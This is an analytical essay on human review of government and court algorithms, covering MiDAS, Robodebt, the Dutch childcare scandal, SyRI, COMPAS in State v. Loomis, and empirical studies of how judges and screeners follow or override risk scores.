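Whether a reviewer helps depends on both how good she is and how often the system is wrong. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 benefit claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its software flags 160 of the fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones, and the agency refuses every flagged claim. It therefore makes 530 errors, by refusing 490 honest claims and paying 40 fraudulent ones.

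The agency now asks a reviewer to look at each flag before the refusal goes out. She clears 40% of the wrong flags, which removes 196 errors. She also clears 10% of the right ones, which adds 16. The total falls from 530 errors to 350.

Let c be the rate at which she corrects wrong flags, k the rate at which she spoils right ones, and w the share of flags that are wrong. For every F flags, she removes cwF errors and adds k(1 − w)F. If both kinds of error are equally costly, she helps only if cw is greater than k(1 − w), which is the same as

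w > k / (c + k).

The threshold for this reviewer is 0.1 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 20%. About 75% of the software's flags are wrong, so she corrects far more flags than she spoils. If she performed just as well with a better system, one that is wrong in only 5% of its flags, she would correct 20 of the 50 wrong flags in every 1,000 and spoil 95 of the 950 right ones. The agency would then make 75 fewer errors per 1,000 flags without her.

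In practice c and k would probably change as well. A better system's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, which would lower c and raise the threshold. Automation bias might make her clear fewer flags, whether right or wrong. If it halved both rates, the threshold would stay at 20% and she would do half as much good or harm, and if it led her to approve everything, she would have no effect.

Whether review helps depends just as much on how bad each kind of mistake is, which the agency has to decide first. If refusing an honest claimant is *a* times as bad as paying a fraudulent one, the threshold becomes *k* / (*ac* + *k*). When *a* is 5, the threshold drops to about 4.8%, and the reviewer is only just worth having even with the better system.

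If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the agency perhaps should never have bought the software. The reviewer removes a third of the software's errors, but 350 remain, and the agency would make only 200 if it scrapped the software and paid every claim. Together, the software and the reviewer stop 144 fraudulent claims but wrongly refuse 294 honest ones, so they are worth using only if paying a fraudulent claim is more than about twice as bad as refusing an honest one.

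### Green's critique of oversight policies

Ben Green, who ran the 2019 experiments with Chen, argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms can protect bad systems. Wilson and colleagues quote his complaint that such policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He thinks the policies fail to help and also do harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm, point to the official who has the final say, and "shirk accountability for any harms that result".

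Wilson and colleagues call a similar practice "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. A supplier or agency mentions a human in the loop to make a system sound safe, without saying what that person does. They suggest asking what effect the person is supposed to have and whether there is evidence of it.

The experiments mostly support Green's doubts about whether people can oversee algorithms effectively, though the LendingClub study is evidence that human review can sometimes improve on an algorithm. His critique applies mainly to oversight meant to catch errors, and less to review that gives claimants a hearing. But agencies usually present oversight as a safeguard against mistakes, and they can test that claim.

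Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using any algorithm for that kind of decision and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. An agency that knows nothing about its reviewers' performance would therefore have to wait, whereas an ordinary oversight policy lets it start using the system.

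Some of the evidence would be fairly cheap to collect. An agency could give its reviewers a realistic mix of old claims whose true status it knows, set the usual time limits, and count how many wrong flags they correct and how many correct ones they wrongly overturn. Doing this before launch would avoid Bainbridge's objection to planting failures in a live system. The agency would need to repeat the test later, because reviewers who do well in the first month may lose the skill once the software handles most of the work.

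## Failures in public administration and who answered for them, from 2013

Several well-documented cases illustrate Green's warning that an agency can adopt a flawed system and then avoid the blame. Governments in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands used four software systems to look for people who had received too much public money. Three contributed to false or unlawful demands against tens or hundreds of thousands of people. A Dutch court stopped the fourth, SyRI, largely because nobody outside the government could check how it worked.

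### MiDAS in Michigan

By 2010, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, and state auditors thought it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency hired contractors to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) lists the system's aims as efficiency, less fraud and more revenue.

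MiDAS began handling claims in October 2013, using "logic trees", or chains of fixed if-then rules. The fullest description of them is in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a case that claimants brought against the contractors and agency managers. When an employer's wage records did not match a claim, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire. She had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post. If she missed the deadline, the software recorded that she had deliberately misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers produced the same finding, even if she also said she had not meant to give false information. MiDAS had no means of assessing intent, which distinguishes fraud from a mistake.

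The claimant then had 30 days to appeal. After that, the software issued a demand for the overpayment, interest and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. If she did not pay, the state could take her tax refunds and part of her wages. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, received a demand for $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380 because she had not answered a questionnaire. The agency had posted the questionnaire to her online account about ten months after she stopped claiming, and she admitted neglecting its messages.

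Agency staff wrote the logic trees, and a contractor turned them into code. Examiners could take over most steps, but they then applied the same trees. A consulting firm had advised the agency to have the software recommend decisions and examiners make them. Even under that plan, examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the software. The firm also wanted to end a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because it seemed too harsh on the claimant, though that hesitation had probably protected some honest people.

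Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015) reported that by August 2015 critics were saying publicly that the system was ruining lives. That month the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, switched off the automatic fraud findings after staff told her that the software was finding fraud too often. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud logic trees but nobody had listened. In a 2021 ruling in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan could not establish which director he had warned. The U.S. Department of Labor told the agency in September 2015 that an automated system may not determine fraud, and formally found a breach of federal rules that November.

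The state's first review covered 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone and overturned 20,965 of them, or 93% (Associated Press, 2017). That figure is still the most often quoted, but the final review covered more cases. The state reported reversing 85% of 40,195 computer-only findings and 44% of another 22,589 that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator, or about 44,000 in total (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

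These rates do not show how often the software wrongly identified an overpayment. The state said most of the claimants it cleared of fraud had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to cheat. If so, the software's main error was to treat silence or a ticked box as proof of intent.

Claimants suffered most of the consequences. Carr reports that some lost homes or cars and some went bankrupt. The state began refunding more than $20.8 million in 2017, but damages took longer. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants had to act within six months of the state first taking their property, which excluded some of them. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), a majority of the same court held that the others could claim damages for a breach of their constitutional right to due process. The state settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final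 approval in January 2024. Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that the settlement covered about 3,200 people, an average of roughly $6,250 each before lawyers' fees.

The state moved one manager, Moffett-Massey, to "special projects" in January 2017. In 2023 a federal appeals court gave her and another manager, Geskey, qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. In its opinion, published on FindLaw as *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the court stressed that the four remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money. Claims against two contractors were still pending then.

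Michigan law now requires a person to verify a fraud finding. On 9 November 2026 the state replaced MiDAS with a system called MiUI. According to *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026), MiUI automates routine tasks so that staff can give more attention to complex claims.

### Robodebt in Australia

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began a scheme, soon nicknamed Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid since 2010. Its software compared the earnings people had reported with their tax records. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax records often gave only a total for the year. The department therefore spread the total evenly over the year, a method known as income averaging.

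Suppose a student has no work for half the year, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming, so she earns A$26,000 for the year. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so she appears to have hidden income while claiming benefits. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, written for The Conversation by an expert who reported to the later inquiry, explains that students are especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

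Before Robodebt, staff examined about 20,000 discrepancies a year and could ask employers for details. In 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week. Recipients had to disprove the discrepancy themselves, sometimes with payslips five or six years old, and if they did not, the department used their average income.

Critics had attacked the scheme publicly by the end of 2016. Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled against income averaging many times, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes. The tribunal did not publish these decisions and the department did not appeal against them, so each one helped only one claimant and the scheme continued. In November 2019, while it was losing a test case in the Federal Court, the government announced that it would no longer raise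 debts on averaged income alone.

By then the robodebt scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that it had collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. An error rate like Michigan's would mislead here, because a debt based only on averaging had no legal basis even if the person owed that amount.

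A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It had heard that officials ignored advice that the scheme might be unlawful, and had heard from mothers whose children died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Scott Morrison, a minister when the scheme began and later prime minister, had testified that officials told him averaging was established practice. The commission rejected this as untrue, the Goulburn Post reports, and Morrison rejects its findings about him. The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* reports that the commission's 57 recommendations included a body with power to monitor automated decisions.

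The government settled a class action in 2020 and cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. The settlement is usually reported as worth A$1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, after evidence from the inquiry gave the claimants grounds to reopen the case.

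Individuals have faced fewer consequences. In a sealed chapter of its report, the commission named people for possible civil or criminal action. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had breached the service's code of conduct. The national anti-corruption body at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it, then reversed that decision in 2025.

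### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays working parents an allowance towards childcare. For more than a decade, until 2019, it treated the allowance as all or nothing. If a parent received €10,000 but could not prove that she had paid €500 of her own share of the costs, the administration could demand the whole €10,000 back. It often assumed fraud or gross negligence and then refused parents a payment plan.

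From 2013 the administration also used a statistical model, trained on earlier applications, to score applications for the risk of error. Until 2018 one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications, so people were involved throughout, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that these officials received no information about why a score was high. Officials also pursued groups of parents without using the model. In 2014 a fraud team stopped the allowances of about 300 families because they all used the same childminding agency.

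The parents' lawyer and the national ombudsman had exposed that case by 2017. That year, a lawyer inside the tax administration advised it to compensate the families, but her managers disregarded the advice. Journalists and two members of parliament kept pressing until the scale of the problem became clear.

*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report of December 2020, concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers and the tax administration. Parliament had passed a law that made little allowance for hardship, and the country's highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing reading of it for years, until October 2019. The data protection authority separately found that the tax administration had used nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, and fined it €2.75 million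 in 2021.

The Dutch government resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next one. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case against the tax administration. Each recognised victim is entitled to at least €30,000. By 2025 about 70,000 parents had applied, the state had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims, and many were still waiting for a decision on further losses. These figures reflect the harm done by the whole recovery policy and do not show how much the model added.

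### SyRI

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch government system for finding benefit, tax and labour fraud. A 2014 law allowed public bodies to combine up to 17 categories of data, such as debts, housing and benefits, about the residents of a chosen neighbourhood. The system compared the data with a risk model and flagged people who seemed worth investigating. Officials then decided whether to investigate, and a flag did not stop anyone's benefits, so most people would call SyRI decision support.

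SyRI ended after civil-rights groups, a trade union and two well-known writers challenged the law behind it, not because of a scandal over false accusations. Its error rate is unknown. The government did not disclose the model or its indicators, or tell people that it had analysed their data, so hardly anyone could find a mistake.

On 5 February 2020 the Hague District Court ruled that the law governing SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but could not verify that the intrusion was proportionate because it could not see how the model worked. It also saw a danger of discrimination, since the government had used SyRI only in poorer neighbourhoods. In *Between Humans and Machines*, Biber (2024) highlights the court's point that citizens could neither anticipate the intrusion nor protect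 themselves against it. She also notes that the court quoted a state advisory body's warning that an agency relying even partly on a self-learning system cannot properly justify its actions.

The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. Nobody received compensation, because the claimants had asked the court to stop the scheme and had not sued for damages. No minister or official lost a job over it.

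### Where a person would have made a difference

One way to locate the fault in each case is to ask whether a careful official following the same rules would have reached the same result. If so, adding one would have changed little.

MiDAS failed this test in two ways. When the software found fraud overnight because a claimant had not answered a questionnaire, nobody had considered whether she had seen it, though a person could have telephoned her. Staff had some part in about 28,000 other cases, but nearly half of those fraud findings were also wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the first 6,872 of these reversals. In 15% of them, the agency had since reached the claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5% it had received relevant documents. In 72%, the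 agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter, the same mistake as Robodebt's. Averaging was agency policy, so an examiner who followed it would have made the same error.

Investigators' judgment probably explains some of the gap between 85% and 44%, but the figures cannot show how much because the agency did not assign cases at random. The cases it referred may have been stronger.

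Robodebt stopped using staff to investigate discrepancies, which made a bad method far more damaging. Staff could not have raised hundreds of thousands of debts in four years if they had still had to investigate each discrepancy. But averaging income without other evidence was unlawful whether a person or a computer did it, so having a clerk approve each debt would have slowed the scheme without making it legal.

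In the Dutch childcare case, people were present at every stage and did not intervene. Automation bias may have influenced the officials who saw an unexplained high score, but it cannot explain the demand that parents repay a full year's allowance over a small error. In making that demand, officials were applying the law as the courts then interpreted it. People also handled SyRI's flags before any penalty, and the court objected to the law that authorised the secret analysis.

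Geskey, the Dutch lawyer and the Australian tribunal members all noticed the problems and objected. The tribunal members could even cancel the debts in the cases they heard, but none of these people could stop the scheme involved. In Baum and Laux's terms, they had no switch for the policy causing the harm, and requiring a human to approve each case would not have given them one.

### The responsibility gap

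The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the best-known account of why it might be impossible to blame anyone for what a machine does. *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) starts from the ordinary view that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know how it will behave and can control it. A machine that keeps learning in use can act in ways its maker could not predict and its operator cannot control, so it would be unfair to hold either responsible. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

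The Dutch childcare model learned its patterns from past applications, so the officials who used it, and even the people who built it, might not have known why it picked out a particular mother. MiDAS and Robodebt are poor examples of this problem, because both applied rules that officials had written and could read.

Even so, the responsibility gap in her case is narrow. People decided to include nationality, to withhold the reasons for a score from the reviewing officials, and to demand back the full allowance. All of that was predictable. It may be that no one is responsible for the model selecting her rather than her neighbour, which matters to her but accounts for only a small part of the injustice.

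### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can be blamed for a failure despite having had little control over what happened. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person can absorb blame and so protect the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the confused crew had to fly by hand. Public attention focused more on the pilots' errors than on the design that had put them in that position.

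The contractors in the MiDAS case similarly argued that the claimants could not blame the automated system, because examiners had taken part in their cases. An agency witness attributed the fraud findings against one claimant, Kristen Mendyk, to an examiner. But the records showed the word "batch", which marked an automatic step, beside each change in status, and the changes happened within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

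The court rejected the contractors' argument because, even if examiners had handled the cases, they had applied logic trees that required them to find fraud when a claimant did not reply. An examiner's name in a file is therefore weak evidence that a person made the decision. No examiner was held liable, so the examiners did not take the full blame.

In 2019 the federal appeals court rebuked agency employees who tried to blame the faulty program they had been "implementing, overseeing and continuing", according to the Sugar Law Center's *Seeking Accountability For Victims of Unemployment Insurance Fraud Scheme* (2019), a statement from the claimants' side.

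### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" began as a demand in the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted more than a soldier pressing a button. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a philosophical definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- Tracking: the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
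- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, and must recognise that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

Robodebt failed the tracking condition because its averaging method could not respond to the proper reason for demanding money from someone, which is that she received more than she was entitled to. The student who truthfully reported no income for half the year and someone who concealed earnings of A$1,000 every fortnight would both have earned A$26,000 over the year, so averaging gave them the same fortnightly income. An impact assessment before launch might well have exposed this flaw.

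Tracing is harder to judge. Averaging is simple arithmetic, and lawyers had advised that using it alone might be unlawful, so some officials knew enough to see what the scheme would do. But tracing also requires someone to accept responsibility, and the commission found remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was legal. Tracing could be said to have failed because nobody accepted responsibility, or to have succeeded because several people plainly should have. The second reading seems better, because the first would let officials escape responsibility by refusing to think about it.

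The definition is useful because it doesn't depend on a person's place in the process. A clerk who approved every averaged debt would have been in the loop, but the scheme would still have failed to track the right reasons. The definition is less useful as a legal test, because people can disagree about which reasons a system ought to track. Dutch officials could have said that their model tracked the law's aim of addressing error and fraud.

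### The reply that there is no gap

One answer to Matthias is that the institution that chose to use the system is answerable for it, however unpredictable the software is, just as employers answer for staff whose behaviour they cannot fully foresee. The philosopher Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), adds that people hold one another responsible in several ways, such as demanding reasons or compensation, so a problem with one of them need not leave a responsibility gap.

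The courts largely held the state responsible without requiring proof of which individual was at fault. The Michigan Supreme Court held that the state can be liable for its agents' violations of constitutional rights whether or not they were following official policy, so the claimants did not have to identify the employee who had caused their loss. In the SyRI case, the state had to justify the law it had passed, so the Hague court did not need to identify a programmer's mistake or a single wrong flag.

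This reply is convincing about who should answer, but less so about what happens to the people who made the choices. When a state pays damages, the money comes from taxpayers, including some of the victims. The MiDAS managers had immunity, and the Dutch prime minister returned to office. If accountability includes consequences that might deter future officials, institutional liability provides only part of it.

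Accountability also depends on someone being able to take the institution to court. SyRI's secrecy made that difficult. In Australia, tribunal rulings were unpublished, so individual victories did not become precedents. In Michigan, more than eight years passed between the agency switching off its automatic fraud findings and a judge approving the settlement.

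## Judges and officials who receive algorithmic advice, from 2016

Four years before the Hague court ruled against SyRI, a court in Wisconsin also considered a secret scoring method, but it let judges keep using the scores as long as they did not treat them as decisive. That condition assumes that a person can consider a score without deferring to it. Researchers have since studied how judges and other officials use such advice in real cases. Some often depart from it and others rarely do, but how often they depart from it is, by itself, weak evidence of how well they judge.

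### State v. Loomis

In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three of the tool's scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge nevertheless cited "the risk assessment tools", along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation. Loomis received six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

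Loomis argued that the judge's use of his COMPAS score violated his right to due process. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, kept its method secret, so he could not test the score's accuracy. The score also described a group of similar offenders instead of him, and it took his sex into account. The state's highest court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could check the report's 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, even if he could not see how the software weighed them. The court also accepted the use of group data because the judge remained free to disagree with the score.

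The court did set limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must carry five cautions:

- The company keeps its method secret.
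- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
- The tool was designed to help corrections staff with treatment, supervision and parole, not to help judges with sentencing.

A judge can easily meet these conditions on paper. The judge in Loomis's case said afterwards that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. But a judge who has seen a score cannot easily know what she would have decided without it. The assurance also leaves the score with little purpose, because a court does not need a score that never changes a sentence. If the score does sometimes change a sentence, the other reasons alone would have led to a different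 one in those cases. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the ruling by writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, which leaves the same difficulty.

### Why written warnings are a weak check

The cautions call for scepticism but don't specify how much, so a judge who takes them seriously still doesn't know whether to treat a score of eight as a seven or a four. The caution about minority offenders, for example, mentions "questions" but not the earlier finding by the news organisation ProPublica that COMPAS falsely labelled Black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe disputes that analysis.

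*State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, makes this criticism and adds two more. Judges cannot evaluate a method they are not allowed to see, and they work in a system that encourages them to use the scores. People also tend to anchor later judgments on an available number, however weak. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result in Loomis's case, admitted that her court had not understood COMPAS. The lawyers could answer few of the court's questions about it, yet the court had refused a brief from Northpointe.

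*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* tested the Wisconsin warnings in an experiment with 878 Americans who had jury experience, using 50 past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed participants' estimates of risk and their confidence, but not their decisions about bail. Using plainer language or telling participants that the machine's accuracy was low made essentially no difference. Strong graphical warnings, combined with feedback and payment for correct answers, made participants follow the advice less, but they became less likely to follow it when it was closer to the truth. The participants were not judges, but the result suggests that a warning can reduce trust in advice without helping people see which advice to trust.

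### Virginia judges and young offenders

In July 2002, Virginia began scoring nonviolent offenders statewide, hoping to divert the least risky quarter from jail or prison and free cells for violent offenders. A prosecutor or probation officer fills in a worksheet, and if the defendant scores below a cut-off, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommends an alternative punishment. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges followed the recommendation in 44% of cases, despite the concern in the Harvard comment that judges would find it hard to defy a score.

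To test whether the ticked box affected sentencing, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, two groups that were alike in almost everything except the recommendation. Those with a ticked box were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. To measure the tool's net effect, Stevenson and Doleac then compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after it arrived, and found that incarceration did not fall. Judges had apparently become harsher towards defendants without the tick as well as more lenient towards those with it, although the state had meant the tool only to reduce sentences. Reoffending did not fall either, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

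Age explains part of this. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while five or more previous spells in adult jail or prison added only nine. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less culpable, and Virginia's judges continued to do so. Defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older defendants, but the increase would have been 15 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation.

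A judge who spares a high-risk 19-year-old may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that prison would still be unjust. This is the problem of omitted payoffs that Kleinberg and colleagues warned of in sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that reluctance to jail young people also affects bail decisions, although the law leaves less room for it there, and that earlier studies therefore overestimated judges' errors. In the version of their study published in 2024, they conclude that following the tool strictly would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people.

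Judges also used their discretion in ways that are harder to defend. The online appendix (2023) compares defendants with the same risk score and the same recommended sentence, after allowing for differences between judges. Defendants under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than older ones, but Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than others. An agency that lets officials correct a tool's harshness towards one group may also let them treat another group more harshly.

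The appendix also suggests that judges lost little information by ignoring the score. Given a randomly chosen defendant who reoffended and another who did not, the score rates the first as riskier about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A more sophisticated model that the researchers built from more data did so 59% of the time. The offenders eligible for scoring were fairly similar, which makes them hard to rank.

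### Kentucky and the value of cover

Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only recommend longer sentences, yet sentences for rape became about 24% shorter after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac attribute this to the protection a low score gives a judge. If she is lenient and the offender commits another crime, she can point to the score as a second opinion. Several judges told them this.

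In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) examined this idea in Kentucky, which has scored defendants before trial since 1976. According to the Minneapolis Fed, the version of the score introduced in March 2011 classed up to 5 points as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. From June 2011, a low or moderate score also came with a recommendation of lenient bail, meaning release without payment. The recommendation added no information about the defendant's risk, so it should have made no difference if judges wanted only a better prediction.

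Algorithmic recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases. Albright infers that the recommendations shielded judges from some of the blame for mistakes, such as releasing someone who is then arrested for violence. On this account, judges can follow an algorithm's advice even if they don't trust it more than their own judgment.

Judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score, so the recommendations widened the racial gap in bail. An audit of the scoring formula alone would not have revealed this disparity, or the one in Green and Chen's experiments with laypeople.

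Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky rose from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the tool. A government that adopts such a tool to reduce its jail population therefore cannot count on the savings projected by a simulation that assumes judges always follow it.

### The randomised trial in Dane County

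Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomly chose the cases in which judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, received a score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA adds up points for nine factors and is intended to help judges decide whom to release before trial. They chose cases at random because, in a before-and-after comparison, some other change can be mistaken for the effect of the tool. The study covered 1,891 cases. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes it as the first field trial of its kind.

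Judges who received the score followed its recommendation about 70% of the time, but they were no better than judges without it at telling which defendants would offend. This result did not vary by race or sex. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis by the same researchers, including Ben-Michael and Imai, counts a decision to demand cash bail as a mistake if the defendant would have behaved well without it. By this measure, following the PSA's recommendations in place of the judge's decisions would have made decisions worse, mainly because more people would have faced cash bail unnecessarily. A large language model given the judge's task also did worse than the judge.

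The New York model, which easily beat the judges, was fitted to hundreds of thousands of local cases, while the PSA is a short checklist, so the two studies' results don't necessarily conflict. The trial shows that the PSA did not help these judges, but leaves open whether another algorithm could have. Courts therefore have reason to test each tool where they intend to use it.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider literature that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. An earlier analysis they cite, covering 22 observational studies, found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

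### The judges who beat the algorithm

Because an average can hide good judges among bad ones, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang looked for the good ones among 62 bail judges in an American city in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. The decisions they used start in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and often overrode it. To allow for the unknown outcomes of jailed defendants, the researchers relied on the chance assignment of cases to judges, as the New York study had.

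When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The researchers then collected details from the case reports that the algorithm had not used. The judges who beat it were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of whether they would misbehave.

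The successful judges seem to have had a better sense of which extra facts mattered, rather than access to more facts. In Meehl's terms, they could recognise a real broken leg. But 10% of 62 judges is about six people, so their habits merit further research but are not yet a basis for training others. The 90% figure is also specific to this setting. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Rambachan, using different assumptions on the New York data, found systematic prediction mistakes among at least 20% of judges.

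A court could use such results to give more discretion to judges whose overrides improve decisions. It would need many cases per judge to tell skill from luck, and it would have to explain to some defendants why their judge could not override the software when other judges could.

### Call screeners and faulty scores

Screeners at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, handled bad advice better than most of those judges. They decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the authorities will later remove the child from home. For a time, a technical fault fed the model wrong information about some families, and the screeners unknowingly saw wrong scores.

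In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the score on their screen was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The screeners had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's records, so they could judge the case themselves. Skitka's students also had reliable gauges but often failed to check them.

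Many of the screeners had presumably done the job before the tool arrived, like Bainbridge's older operators, and that experience may have helped them recognize wrong scores. Their successors will lack it, because they will have seen a score with every call. Although the screeners resisted wrong scores more than correct ones, the study does not show that they caught every error.

Overrides in Allegheny also affected racial disparities differently from those in Kentucky and Virginia. Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated. The screeners' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. The effect of discretion on fairness therefore depends on who exercises it and what they know, so an agency has to measure that effect locally.

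### How to read an override rate

Some officials almost never override the software. In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could receive. Jobcentre staff could change the profile but did so in 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation reported that officers kept the automatic rating about 95% of the time.

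| Tool | What officials did with its advice | What has happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS in Wisconsin | The corrections department expected its staff to disagree in about 10% of cases | Judges may still consider it within the limits set in 2016 |
| Virginia's score for nonviolent offenders | Judges followed 44% of recommendations for diversion | The state revised it after 2013 and dropped employment and marital status |
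| Kentucky's 2011 bail score | Releases rose by 4 points instead of a possible 37 | The state replaced it in July 2013 |
| PSA in Dane County | Judges followed about 70% of recommendations | The PSA remains in use in American courts |
| Allegheny's screening tool | Screeners resisted wrong scores more than correct ones | The county has since revised it |
| Poland's unemployment profiles | Staff changed 0.58% | The government abolished them in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against their legal basis |
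| VioGén in Spain | Police kept about 95% of ratings | Spain introduced a new version, VioGén 2, in 2025 |

An official who studies every file will still agree with a good system most of the time, so the Polish and Spanish figures do not prove rubber-stamping. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and each overrides 50, or 5%. In the first office, staff override exactly the wrong ones, and no errors remain. In the second, they choose at random, so they correct two or three wrong recommendations, overturn 47 or 48 right ones, and end up with about 95 errors.

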